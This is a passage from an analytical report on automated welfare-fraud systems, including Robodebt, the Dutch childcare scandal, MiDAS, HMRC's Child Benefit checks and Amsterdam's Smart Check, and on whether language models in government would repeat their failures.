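None of these conflicts has a permanent solution, and the balance shifts with the political climate. In the early 2010s Dutch politicians emphasised efficiency and action against fraud. After the childcare scandal they put more emphasis on care and service, but AI and staff shortages have recently made efficiency a priority again. Safeguards that depend on staff time are therefore at risk when priorities change, even if they work well.

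Data exchange also causes trouble. The agencies share information through a network called SUWInet, but they may define the same term differently or receive an update late. A change in one database can also automatically affect decisions elsewhere. *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems*, another Delft study, found a related problem with Wajong, a disability benefit for young people. Each organisation carried out its own laws, and no body had overall control to prevent those laws from overlapping.

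Segeren and colleagues did not produce specific safety constraints, the rules that would prevent the hazards. They found this hard to do for such a broad system, and they acknowledge that choosing what to include could make the analysis subjective. Segeren was a research intern at the Dutch Data Protection Authority and later joined its department for algorithm oversight. They found that this department had no formal powers over algorithms at the time, which is a matter of law and easy to check, but the department has an interest in the conclusion that supervisors need more power.

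### Robodebt as a worked example

The following analysis is this reference's own application of STPA to Robodebt, using facts from the official inquiries and court cases.

| Element | In Robodebt |
|---|---|
| Loss | Someone pays money they do not owe, or goes without necessities because the department is collecting it |
| Hazard | The department is collecting a debt for a fortnight without evidence of what the person earned in it |
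| Bad conditions | The person has moved, has no old payslips or cannot use the website |
| Unsafe control action | The department issues a debt notice when its only evidence is the averaged tax figure |
| Faulty process model | Annual pay divided by 26 is what the person earned each fortnight |
| Missing feedback | The employer's record of when the person worked and what they earned |
| Constraint | The department must not issue a debt for a fortnight until it has evidence of earnings in that fortnight |

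Issuing a debt notice is unsafe when the department's only evidence is the average. But if an employer's records show that a man worked while he was claiming benefits, the department should ask for the money back.

To enforce the constraint, the software would leave a fortnight's earnings blank when it had no evidence for them and calculate no debt for that fortnight. An officer would then use the department's legal power to ask the employer. In the earlier example of a woman who worked only from January to June, the officer would learn when she had started work and close the case. In Deanna Amato's case, the department would have found a debt of A$1.48 before it took her tax refund.

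The constraint would also have made the scheme much more expensive. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. At that rate, officers would have had to make enquiries in about 470,000 of the 783,000 reviews planned for 2016–17, and the government would have had to give up much of the expected savings.

Managers would still have needed a count of the debts that reviews or tribunals cancelled, to see whether the constraint was working.

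Enbergs suggests that an agency could get an even earlier warning by writing down the assumptions on which the safety of its system depends, then watching for signs that one of them is wrong. Robodebt depended on the assumption that people would reply if they did not owe the money, and the pilots gave the department good reason to doubt it. Enbergs tested his proposal only in a workshop and says it needs empirical studies to show whether it works.

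In 2015 the department already had the information it needed to identify the right constraint, including the pilot results, although the right constraint is easy to find after a scandal. Keeping the lawyers' warning about averaging in the proposal would have had much the same effect as the constraint. The analysis explains how Robodebt produced false debts better than it explains why officials went ahead with it.

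### What rival accounts explain better

Amnesty International's account of racial profiling explains who came under suspicion in the Netherlands. Almost all of the 317 people whom officials classified as fraudsters in the Eindhoven case had dual citizenship, which a badly run register alone would not explain. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully processed data on dual nationality, and had used people's first nationality in its risk models and its search for organised crime. Emails, minutes and work instructions also contained racist statements by officials. In 2022 the junior finance minister, Marnix van Rij, acknowledged institutional racism, but said that the unequal treatment was unintentional and had also affected single people and people on low incomes.

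Enbergs lists "unfairness and biases" as a technical hazard of the risk models and a suspicious culture as another. This is too weak a description of an authority that used nationality as a sign of risk. But racism cannot explain why a missing signature cost a parent the whole allowance, or why averaging created false debts in Australia and Michigan, where the formulas did not use origin.

Austerity politics explains why governments wanted automation. In a submission quoted in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, the public sector union said that the Australian department had lost many permanent staff in the five years before Robodebt. Dutch municipalities took on more responsibility for social care in 2015 with reduced budgets, and digital systems increasingly replaced face-to-face contact. But austerity does not explain which ways of saving money are dangerous. Denmark's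 checks also grew partly out of budget agreements, yet they are not known to have produced mass false debts. STPA can identify the employer enquiry as the step that Australia should not have removed.

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computerisation moves discretion, the freedom to judge individual cases, from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. This explains why an official in Michigan could not excuse a claimant who had missed a questionnaire, since the people who wrote the logic trees had already decided how to interpret a missing response. *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026) makes the related proposition that public servants will underestimate their influence on public algorithms until they see themselves as designers.

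A designer can choose a correct rule, so moving discretion to designers does not by itself make decisions wrong. Returning it to staff would not necessarily prevent errors, since human debt collectors in the Netherlands misread the checkbox. Segeren and colleagues say that human intervention is meaningful only if staff have the knowledge, ability and freedom to act.

Oldenhof and colleagues blame an "institutional void", which means that legal, ethical and quality rules are missing or unable to deal with new technology. In their view, the pursuit of more data and control then displaces the values of welfare work, such as personal attention. Their account explains better than STPA why nothing stopped the Dutch risk model before the authority used it, since nobody had assessed its risks to human rights. They describe a similar problem with Amsterdam's Top 400 and Top 600, lists of people whom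 the city considers at risk of offending. A lawyer warned of a monitoring-list loop like the one in welfare agencies, in which police were more likely to arrest people on the lists, police encounters added notes to their files, and more notes moved them up the lists.

The word "void" is a poor description of some of the evidence. Dutch law already required authorities to give reasons for their decisions and act proportionately, and Oldenhof and colleagues themselves say that the tax authority violated these duties. Australia's Robodebt scheme also broke an existing law. In both countries, poor enforcement was a more serious problem than gaps in the law.

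The closest rival to STPA is the account by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, which also uses systems thinking. They describe four mechanisms in Robodebt:

1. Ministers and managers concentrated on savings and welfare fraud and did not consider other effects.
2. They combined a crude algorithm with too little human involvement, so the scheme could not deal with irregular incomes.
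3. They dismissed the harm because the scheme was bringing in money.
4. Campaigners, lawyers and courts slowly built up enough pressure to stop it.

The department's reported savings explain the long delay better than missing feedback does. Complaints and tribunal decisions reached the department, but it could also report about A$865 million in savings by the end of 2018. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the result "escalation of commitment", the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. The department improved its letters and website between 2017 and 2019, but it kept using averaging and still expected people to disprove their debts.

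The system safety analysis is based on public documents, and its stated limitations include the lack of direct access to decision-makers. It was also published before the Royal Commission. Later evidence showed that some officials had deliberately misled others, so limited vision cannot be the whole explanation. The model would be hard to use in advance because it calls for managers to consider a wider range of effects but does not identify the particular order they should forbid.

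### Do control diagrams hide political choices?

Critics can object that a control diagram makes a political decision look like an engineering fault. Parliament's demand for tougher recovery and a misunderstood checkbox both appear as arrows, which suggests that better design could have fixed either.

This objection applies to Enbergs's thesis. He treats policy largely as a condition outside the system and does not judge whether the system's purpose was right. Even if the tax authority had repaired the register, the monitoring list and the checkbox, it would still have demanded €9,000 from the mother in the earlier example, who had underpaid her childminder by €200, though it might have given her a payment plan. Enbergs mentions that the all-or-nothing rule turned mistakes into harm, but his constraints concern how the authority ran its own processes.

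Analysts can avoid this by including political decisions in the system they study. Segeren and colleagues treat politicians' laws and policies as possible unsafe control actions. In the Robodebt example, an analyst could add the cabinet's decision to budget for savings before anyone had tested the assumptions behind them. But a broader analysis is harder to turn into specific rules, as Segeren and colleagues found.

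The choice of losses is political too. Nearly everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about how many wrongful debts are acceptable to recover money from people who do owe it. de Troya and colleagues write that analysts usually consult designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators, a list that leaves out benefit recipients. Their example treats the wrongful denial of benefits as the loss to prevent. A ministry could instead choose unrecovered overpayments, and the same method would help it build a system that recovered as much as possible. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, argues that the digital welfare state needs democratic values, the experience of the people it affects and meaningful ways to contest it. STPA does not supply any of these by itself.

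Enbergs concludes that individuals or groups can hardly be singled out for blame in the Dutch scandal because the unsafe conditions were spread across the whole system. *A safe and just algorithm start with a systems perspective*, a TU Delft article on Dobbe's work, argues that staff must be able to raise problems without fear of repercussions. This is a good reason not to punish a debt collector who misunderstood a checkbox. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two Australian officials had intentionally misled others. A lie and a lost report look the same on a control diagram, so an inquiry still has to establish who knew what.

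The objection therefore shows that STPA is incomplete, but the method can still be useful because written constraints can make a political choice easier to see. If a proposal says that the department may not demand money without evidence for the fortnight in question, someone has to remove that sentence before the scheme can go ahead. The legal warning in the Robodebt proposal disappeared within weeks, so a written constraint would also have needed protection, such as a rule that the department running the scheme could not remove it without an independent lawyer's agreement.

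## Do the patterns hold when other programmes are counted?

We know a great deal about Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare scandal because they went wrong. Courts and commissions rarely look into benefit checks that cause no trouble, and nobody keeps a list of them. Studying only the scandals therefore creates selection bias, because a feature that appears in all of them may be just as common in programmes that never harmed anyone.

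Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 agencies run automated benefit checks and 10 of them end in scandal.

| | 10 scandals | 90 other programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Agency has a savings target | 10 | 81 |
| Agency demands money when people do not reply | 9 | 9 |

In this example, demanding money from people who do not reply is a warning sign of scandal, but having a savings target is not. Half of the 18 agencies that make such demands end in scandal, compared with 1 of the other 82. Of the 91 agencies with a savings target, 10 end in scandal, which is 11 per cent, hardly more than the 10 per cent for all agencies. Someone who studied only the scandals would miss this difference, because nearly all of them have both features.

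Nobody has the real figures for the 90 quiet programmes, so the best alternative is to compare cases that ended differently, starting with the six main ones.

### Scoring the six cases

| Case | Fraud mandate | Reversed burden of proof | Opacity | Slow external correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Present: savings in the 2015 budget | Present: an averaged income became a debt unless the person disproved it | Partial: the department did not make the averaging clear, but the Ombudsman described it publicly in 2017 | Present: over two and a half years from the first key ruling to the end |
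| Dutch childcare benefits | Present: anti-fraud teams that had to earn back their cost | Present: officials presumed that most people they dealt with were guilty | Present: blacked-out files and unexplained stops | Present: the highest court backed full repayment until 2019 |
| MiDAS | Partial: staff cuts and penalty income, but no known savings target | Present: silence could count as fraud | Partial: notices went to accounts many people no longer used | Partial: the agency switched it off itself, but damages took until 2024 |
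| Rotterdam | Partial: a yearly number of re-examinations, but no known savings target | Absent: an official had to find a breach | Partial: auditors wanted more openness, and the city later released the model | Absent: the city stopped in the year of the audits |
| Sweden | Partial: the agency relied on its own fraud estimates | Partial: parents waited without money but did not have to disprove a debt | Present: parents did not know an algorithm had flagged them | Present: about seven years after the inspectorate's finding |
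| Denmark | Present: wider powers and published savings | Absent: a data match only opens a case | Partial: letters mention register matching but not the criteria | Unknown: no official body has ruled against the models |

The fraud mandate and opacity appear at least partly in all six cases, so they alone cannot explain why only three produced false accusations on a large scale. Slow correction does not fit well either, because it is clearest in Australia, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Michigan's agency acted fairly quickly. Only the reversed burden of proof is fully present in the three cases with mass false accusations and no others.

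That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because some entries are close calls, which are easy to resolve in favour of a theory when the outcome is already known. MiDAS, for example, would have a full fraud mandate if penalty income counted as one. Denmark and Sweden are also only provisionally classed as harmless, because there are no counts of wrongful claims for them. Programmes outside the original six are a better test.

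### Norway: a wrong rule and no algorithm

From at least 2012 until 2019, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) required people on sickness, care and some other benefits to stay in Norway. This broke European Economic Area rules, which allow people to move freely between member countries. NAV wrongly demanded repayment from at least 2,400 people who had spent time elsewhere in the area. Courts convicted about 80 people of fraud, some of whom went to prison.

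Parliament, the courts and NAV had all misread the same European rules, and that misreading, not faulty software, was at the centre of the case. NAV also did not need to reverse the burden of proof. It could show, for example, that a man had spent three weeks in Spain, and he might well have admitted it. But NAV wrongly believed that the trip disqualified him from his benefit, and an appeal could not help him while the judge shared that belief.

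So an agency can wrongly accuse large numbers of people without using an algorithm, even when it has good evidence of the facts. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule was partly such a case. Software might have spread Norway's mistake faster, but it would not have caused it.

### The UK: the same data with one check removed

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit. It matched claimants against the Home Office's airline data to find people who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. A parent who had emigrated would usually no longer qualify.

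Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that HMRC aimed to prevent £355 million in fraud and error over five years and received funding for 180 new staff. Its 2024 pilot needed only 15 investigators to stop Child Benefit for 2,600 people who had left the UK.

In the pilot, HMRC also checked Pay As You Earn records, which show the wages British employers report. A claimant with a current British salary has probably not emigrated. HMRC dropped this early check when the full rollout began in August 2025. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and most had to fill in long questionnaires to prove they were eligible.

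By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 59 per cent of these claimants, about 14,000 people, were eligible, according to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, a press release from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gives a higher figure, more than 17,000 families, but the watchdog's is safer because it comes from HMRC's records of settled cases. The Detail and the Guardian had exposed the problem, finding that the travel data included flights people had booked but never taken, so a family that cancelled its holiday could look as if it had left the country.

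The pilot and the rollout allow a rare comparison of two versions of one programme, with the same agency, data and purpose. In *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office calculated that 54 per cent of the matches investigated in the pilot were ineligible claimants, compared with 38 per cent in the rollout. The comparison is imperfect because HMRC also changed its letters and worked on a much larger scale. But the Office attributes the much higher number of eligible people whose payments stopped to the missing wage check.

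HMRC corrected itself quickly. Within two to four weeks of the first problems in mid-October, it brought back the wage check, restored some payments automatically and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Since the relaunch in March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to reply before stopping their payments. In a letter to parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), welcomed the watchdog's report and accepted that such checks need proper safeguards.

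The quick response limited the harm, but about 14,000 eligible claimants had already lost payments. HMRC had also measured the wrong things. It could report £60 million in savings from the rollout but could not tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, eligible families had waited to get their payments back. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC points out that complaints remained few, but this is weak evidence of satisfaction because these people had just spent weeks proving where they lived.

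### Amsterdam: a careful model that did not work

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer review. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more unjustified applications among them, and treat groups equally. The model used 15 variables, none of which directly recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background, and its design let staff see how each variable affected the score.

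The city also had to decide what equal treatment meant. The figures for its original model show why this was difficult:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

On the measure in the second row, the model seems unfair to non-Dutch applicants, who were about 30 per cent more likely to be flagged without good reason. Flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so the model seems unfair to them on the measure in the third row. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An imperfect model cannot treat groups equally on every such measure when they really differ in how often they have a problem.

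To reduce the bias, the city reweighted old case files in the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. On test data, this removed most of the difference between the two groups.

Then the city tried the model on real applications in the summer of 2023. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but investigators were hardly any more likely to find a problem than under the old method. One reason was probably the training data, in which more than half of the applications deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged about 7 per cent. A higher threshold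 would have reduced the flags but might not have removed the new bias. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

Amsterdam's model was biased and not very accurate, like Rotterdam's, but it is not known to have caused false accusations. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, after the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it really needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The entry still lists better accuracy and more equal treatment among the model's advantages, although the pilot's results contradicted both, so publishing information about an algorithm does not ensure that the information is accurate.

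The case is only modest evidence that these safeguards work, because the pilot lasted a few months and some applicants went through investigations they would otherwise have avoided. It is better evidence about stopping a programme, because the city measured its errors against goals it had set in advance and could see that it had missed them.

### Los Angeles County: wrong predictions that give people money

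Los Angeles County uses a model to find people who are likely to lose their homes, and then offers them help (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025, *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*). The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the model on linked county records. The county picks names at random from the model's list of people at high risk. Staff contact these people and offer a case manager and money for rent, food, debts or other needs. Participants receive an average of US$6,469 over four to six months.

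Most of the people on the list would probably have kept their homes anyway. Janey Rountree, who directs the institute, told LAist that the model finds people with about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless. If the county helps 100 of them, about 75 are false positives, like innocent people on a fraud list, but the error gives them money they didn't need to stay housed. The county spends a little over US$12,000 per household in total, so even if its help always worked, it would spend about US$48,000 for each household it kept from homelessness.

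Nobody knows yet how often the help works. Among people the unit tried to contact in its early phase, those who enrolled were 71 per cent less likely to use street outreach or temporary housing over the next 18 months. About 6 of the 335 people enrolled used these services, compared with about 21 expected from the comparison group. On the broadest measure of homelessness, the difference was 14 per cent and not statistically significant. The people who enrolled may have been easier to help from the start, and Blackwell and colleagues say their result is not causal. Results from a randomised trial are due in 2027.

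The county has used sensitive records about arrests and psychiatric admissions to single out people who never asked for help. The same records would be useful to a fraud investigator, but the programme cannot stop anyone's benefit or demand money, so its mistakes cannot create debts. The model does miss some people who later lose their homes, and they go without help, as they would have without the programme.

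### Dedyaev's ratchet

The Los Angeles programme is the exception in Dedyaev's 2026 comparison of six American systems. The other five are MiDAS, New York's system for detecting unemployment fraud, Illinois's system for assigning people to health plans, a tool that scores child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and a Washington State programme for young people leaving foster care. Including systems that did not become punitive is a good response to selection bias.

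Dedyaev uses process tracing, which means reconstructing events from documents to see what led to what. He describes each system at two or three points in time, 14 in all, and scores it each time on six questions:

- Does the system do what the agency says it is for?
- How good are the appeals?
- How firmly does the law tie people's rights to the system?
- Where in the process does human judgment come in?
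- Which results does the agency advertise?
- Who bears the cost of false positives?

This gives 84 scores from 52 documents. He uses them to argue that welfare systems work like a ratchet, moving easily from support towards control but hardly at all back. Money saved and violations found are easy to count, so they appear in budgets and speeches, while averted crises are hard to count. Ordinary budget politics therefore pushes systems towards control, and laws and software then keep them there. Reversing this takes a court, a new law or a scandal.

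He thinks the decisive factor is who bears the burden of false positives. If the state bears it, as in Los Angeles, there is no penalty that could gradually become harsher. His Washington case supports the idea that lawmakers can also easily secure a helpful purpose, since the state legislature strengthened the foster care programme's aims through ordinary bills in 2018 and 2022.

The main weakness of Dedyaev's argument is that it is circular. He defines a supportive system as one in which the state bears the burden of false positives, and a controlling system as one that shifts it to recipients. He then concludes that who bears that burden decides whether a system is supportive or controlling. The claim would be informative if he had measured the outcome separately, for instance by counting the people who lost money they were entitled to.

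He also did all the scoring himself, knowing how each case had ended, so we can't tell how often a second researcher would have agreed. He published his scoring rules, so someone else could check his scores. He admits that disputed systems leave more documents, so changes that drew little opposition may be missing from his evidence.

Some of his facts are wrong or doubtful. To test whether crises explain the results, he treats New York's and Michigan's unemployment systems as products of the pandemic, but Michigan's system, MiDAS, began in 2013. He presents MiDAS and the Los Angeles model as the same broad type of system, although MiDAS applied fixed rules to individual records rather than predicting risk. He also calls the Los Angeles evaluation "independent", but the California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* shows that the same institute provides the model and runs the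 trial.

Dedyaev stated in advance what would count against the ratchet, including a reversal through ordinary management at a modest cost. Michigan comes close to such a reversal because the agency itself ended the automatic findings, although claimants had already sued. Amsterdam abandoned its model without a court order, and HMRC restored its wage check within weeks of bad publicity. But none of the three became a support programme, and HMRC has kept its savings projection. The evidence suggests that managers can fix a dangerous step quickly while the pressure to find overpayments stays the same.

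### Why agencies give up algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 campaigns against algorithms in fields from policing to chatbots. In 24, at least one organisation had abandoned the algorithm by the time of the study. The researchers drew up a timeline of each case from public sources and looked for what the quick and the slow endings had in common.

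Campaigns tended to go through the same stages: someone discovered the system or the harm, critics gathered evidence and spread it, and the owner responded and then decided. Most of the abandoned systems ended because the owner chose to end them. When a court or regulator forced the decision, it took much longer, often years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho needed 2,000 hours and over US$40,000 in expert fees to reach a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' home care.

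Two of their findings fit the welfare cases well. Algorithms stayed in use longer when the people they were used on did not know about them, as with Swedish parents. They were also harder to remove when other work depended on them. Amsterdam could return to its caseworkers, while the Australian department needed the automated process to meet its savings forecast.

They also found that press coverage often made programmes end sooner. Oregon had trialled a child welfare tool for four years and stopped using it two weeks after an Associated Press story. HMRC's rapid changes fit this pattern, but Robodebt does not, since it lasted almost three years under heavy public criticism.

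Johnson and colleagues included an algorithm only if somebody had abandoned it or called for its abandonment, so they could compare how quickly algorithms were abandoned, but not harmful systems with harmless ones. They also seem to confuse two Dutch cases. They write that the court in the SyRI case stopped an algorithm that had falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, but those accusations happened in the childcare scandal.

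### Which patterns separate harmful programmes from the rest

The same four questions can be put to the new cases, with the harm in the last column.

| Case | Fraud mandate | Reversed burden of proof | Opacity | Slow external correction | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Unknown | Absent: NAV could prove the stays abroad | Absent: the rule itself was open | Partial: the practice lasted at least seven years, and courts convicted people under it | At least 2,400 wrongful repayment demands and about 80 wrongful convictions |
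| UK | Present: a savings target | Present: payments stopped until people proved they were eligible | Unknown: whether the letters mentioned the travel data | Absent: changes within weeks | About 14,000 eligible claimants suspended |
| Amsterdam | Partial: fewer wrongful payments, but also fewer investigations | Absent: staff had to investigate first | Absent: a public register, and code released on request | Absent: the city stopped by itself | More investigations |
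| Los Angeles County | Absent | Absent | Partial: it screens people who never applied | Does not apply | None known |

Of the ten programmes, five caused wrongful demands, accusations or suspensions on a large scale. Four of those five clearly reversed the burden of proof, and none of the other five clearly did. Reversing the burden of proof is the only one of the four patterns that separates the two groups reasonably well. Part of this is true almost by definition, but model accuracy, for example, does not separate them as well. Rotterdam and Amsterdam had poor models without mass false accusations, while Australia's programme caused large-scale harm with software that did exactly what its designers wanted.

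The explanation for Norway is different. There, and partly in the Netherlands, officials and courts shared a mistaken view of the law. The missing safeguard was a body that read the law independently, and better evidence about each person would not have helped.

The fraud mandate is too common in enforcement programmes to predict much by itself, although it was part of the cause in Australia. Slow correction did not separate the groups either, but it prolonged people's suffering, which explains why Robodebt did more damage than the British suspensions even though both began with the same kind of shortcut.

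Opacity is the hardest pattern to judge because it hides the evidence needed to judge it. Sweden's system was among the most secretive of the ten, and it counts as relatively harmless only because the agency has not published how many parents waited for money they were entitled to. If that number turned out to be large, Sweden would look much like the UK, except that no one outside the agency would have known how many parents were waiting.

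## Would the same patterns make more capable automated government fail?

None of the ten programmes used a language model, which can read a letter, answer questions about it and draft a reply. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and Rotterdam's model sorted people by a fixed list of variables. Governments are now bringing much more capable software into the same kinds of offices, so the old failures are a useful guide only if they did not depend on the old technology.

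### What governments are deploying

| Where | What the software does | Who decides about the benefit | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, three national projects | Writes notes of conversations, answers citizens' questions, supports staff decisions | Caseworkers | Rollout planned from 2026 |
| Sweden, AI workshop | Shared AI work for public agencies | Nobody, since it handles no individual cases | Two agencies reported on it in January 2026 |
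| Sweden, proposed new powers | Selects people for checks | Investigators | Proposal |
| US states, Medicaid work rules | Reads documents, compares records, helps people send proof | State agencies, which can confirm some people from records alone | Required from January 2027 |
| Colorado and New Hampshire, unemployment insurance | Helps staff assess claims, collects fuller information at the start | Agency staff | Pilots |

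The Danish government agreed on its three projects with the associations of municipalities and regions in December 2025. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Storskalaprojekter mv* (2026) describes their purpose as helping with administrative and routine tasks, such as writing up conversations with citizens. But caseworkers rely on what is in the file. If the software records that a widow "lives with" a friend she only visits, the office might wrongly stop her supplement for living alone. On 16 August 2026 the ombudsman gave the ministry eight weeks to explain how far the projects had come and to list other AI projects across the state.

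In July 2025, the Swedish government asked the Social Insurance Agency and the tax agency to study the conditions for an AI workshop serving the whole public administration. A separate official inquiry, which matters more to benefit recipients, proposed giving the Social Insurance Agency and the pensions agency more freedom to use data analysis to select cases for checks. It also proposed keeping the methods, models and risk factors secret where disclosure could defeat the purpose. The Social Insurance Agency did not stop using its risk profile for parents until the summer of 2025.

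In its *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro (SOU 2025:108)* (2026), Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) opposed the selection proposal. It objected that the inquiry left the agencies to work out how to avoid discrimination and did not discuss earlier experience with such models. But it supported better data management, which agencies need to make correct decisions.

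The American systems affect people most directly. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. From 1 January 2027, 44 states, counting Washington, DC, must make coverage for many adults conditional on work, according to *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* by the health policy research organisation KFF.

El Cronista's *If you’re on Medicaid, a new 80-hour work rule could start* describes a rule requiring adults on Medicaid to work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least US$580. Some people are exempt, including those caring for a young child and those who are "medically frail". If the state cannot confirm that someone meets the rule, it sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to prove their hours or their exemption. After that, the state can end their coverage.

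Six state agencies have committed to using AI to administer Medicaid work requirements, and 21 more are considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026). KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that Maryland and New Mexico plan to analyse medical claims data, presumably to find people whose illness exempts them. Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma plan to use software that interacts with enrollees and helps them upload proof.

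Contractors offer more automation than most states have bought. Deloitte advertises automated verification and ready-made AI agents, which are programs that can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Officials in focus groups for KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions* worried that many new products were untested and might not work as described.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

The argument that the old patterns carry over is that their causes lay mostly outside the software. In Dobbe's account of Leveson's theory, any controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the ability to act, a way to observe the situation, and a model of it. More capable software mainly improves the model, though it may also observe more because it can read scanned payslips. But ministers still set the goal, and the software still lacks any payslips that people haven't sent.

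Suppose a cleaner works 90 hours a month for several households that pay her in cash. The state finds no wages in its records and sends a notice to her old address. She loses her health insurance even if the software reads every document it receives correctly. Money Talks News' *Medicaid Work Requirements Hit 43 States by Jan. 1* reports that people who lose Medicaid for this reason are also ineligible for the tax credits that subsidise private insurance.

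About 18,000 people lost Medicaid coverage when Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, according to Money Talks News' *Medicaid Work Requirements Go National*. KFF Health News reports that most of them lost it because they had not submitted the paperwork correctly in time. This happened without artificial intelligence. Software that helps people send documents could prevent some of these losses, but only among people who know they have to send something, and many in Arkansas did not.

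Wisconsin officials estimate that about 63,000 adults could lose coverage and that not covering them would save US$532.6 million in a year, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. That is an average of about US$8,450 per person, and the state saves money whether or not the person met the rule. A state that keeps ineligible people enrolled also risks enforcement under federal fraud rules, so officials have a reason to prefer wrongly removing people to wrongly keeping them enrolled.

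*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare work, makes this argument more broadly. Agencies that adopt language models because of austerity might use them to control access to services more tightly, overlook people who fall through gaps in the rules, and justify further cuts. This is a prediction about motives, and the study does not measure how often it comes true.

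### Harm before correction

A simple relation shows why a lower error rate may not reduce the total harm:

harm before correction = decisions per year × false-accusation rate × years to correction

The false-accusation rate is the share of decisions that wrongly accuse someone. The years run from the first wrong decision to the day the agency stops the practice. For MiDAS's computer-only findings, the relation gives the roughly 34,000 false findings the agency counted.

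| | Fraud findings per year | Share that are false | Years to correction | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 21,900 | 85% | 1.83 | about 34,000 |
| Ten times the findings at a tenth of the error rate | 219,000 | 8.5% | 1.83 | about 34,000 |
| The same, but corrected after two months | 219,000 | 8.5% | 0.17 | about 3,100 |

If an agency cuts its error rate tenfold but makes ten times as many decisions, it does the same amount of harm. This is a real possibility because cost partly limits how many checks agencies make. The Australian department went from about 20,000 manual reviews a year to a planned 783,000, or 39 times as many. To keep the yearly harm from rising, it would have had to cut its error rate by the same factor.

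This growth has limits, since Michigan did not have ten times as many claimants to accuse. But an agency can check types of claim that used to be too small to bother with, and it can check the same people more often. The American law requires states to review eligibility at least twice a year.

The three factors also affect each other. Michigan's staff noticed that the software was finding fraud too often, which was easier to see because 85 per cent of its findings were wrong. If only 8.5 per cent had been wrong, caseworkers might have treated each complaint as an exception, and the agency might have taken longer to react.

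Language models also make errors that are harder for people to challenge as a group. Robodebt applied one unlawful rule to everyone, so a single test case could undermine the whole scheme. If a model misreads a contract in one case and overlooks a doctor's letter in another, there may be no common rule for a judge to strike down, and each person would have to show what went wrong in their own file.

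The relation gives only the number of false accusations, so a family that waits two weeks for its money adds as much to the total as a worker who faces a penalty of four times the alleged debt. It also leaves out the benefits of accurate checks, such as money that the agency rightly recovers. An agency could reasonably run more checks if each error did little damage and staff corrected it quickly.

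### What capable software could repair

Better software would have helped with some of the old failures. A language model could have read the payslips of Ms D, the Robodebt complainant who could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. According to Stanford Health Policy, such models are good at extracting specific facts from messy documents, including scanned payslips and handwritten clinical notes, and can pass uncertain cases to staff. They are riskier for deciding whether someone is medically frail, because that requires judging how far an illness limits the person's ability to work.

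Software could also look for money that the state owes people. A program that recalculated every fortnight could report underpayments, such as the one in Deanna Amato's case, as readily as debts. Los Angeles County already uses predictions to offer people help, and a more capable system could also fill in their applications.

More capable systems could also give better explanations. A language model could tell a claimant which document was missing and what would change the result, in the language she reads best. EU law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and explanations that take less work to produce would make that right easier to exercise.

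How much would this achieve? Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, examined this question for Rotterdam's risk model. They mapped the organisation around the model, used STPA to find five ways in which its control could fail, and asked whether ideal explanations of the scores would help:

| How control could fail | Could ideal explanations help? |
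|---|---|
| Poor or inappropriate data go into the model | No, because people have to judge which data are suitable |
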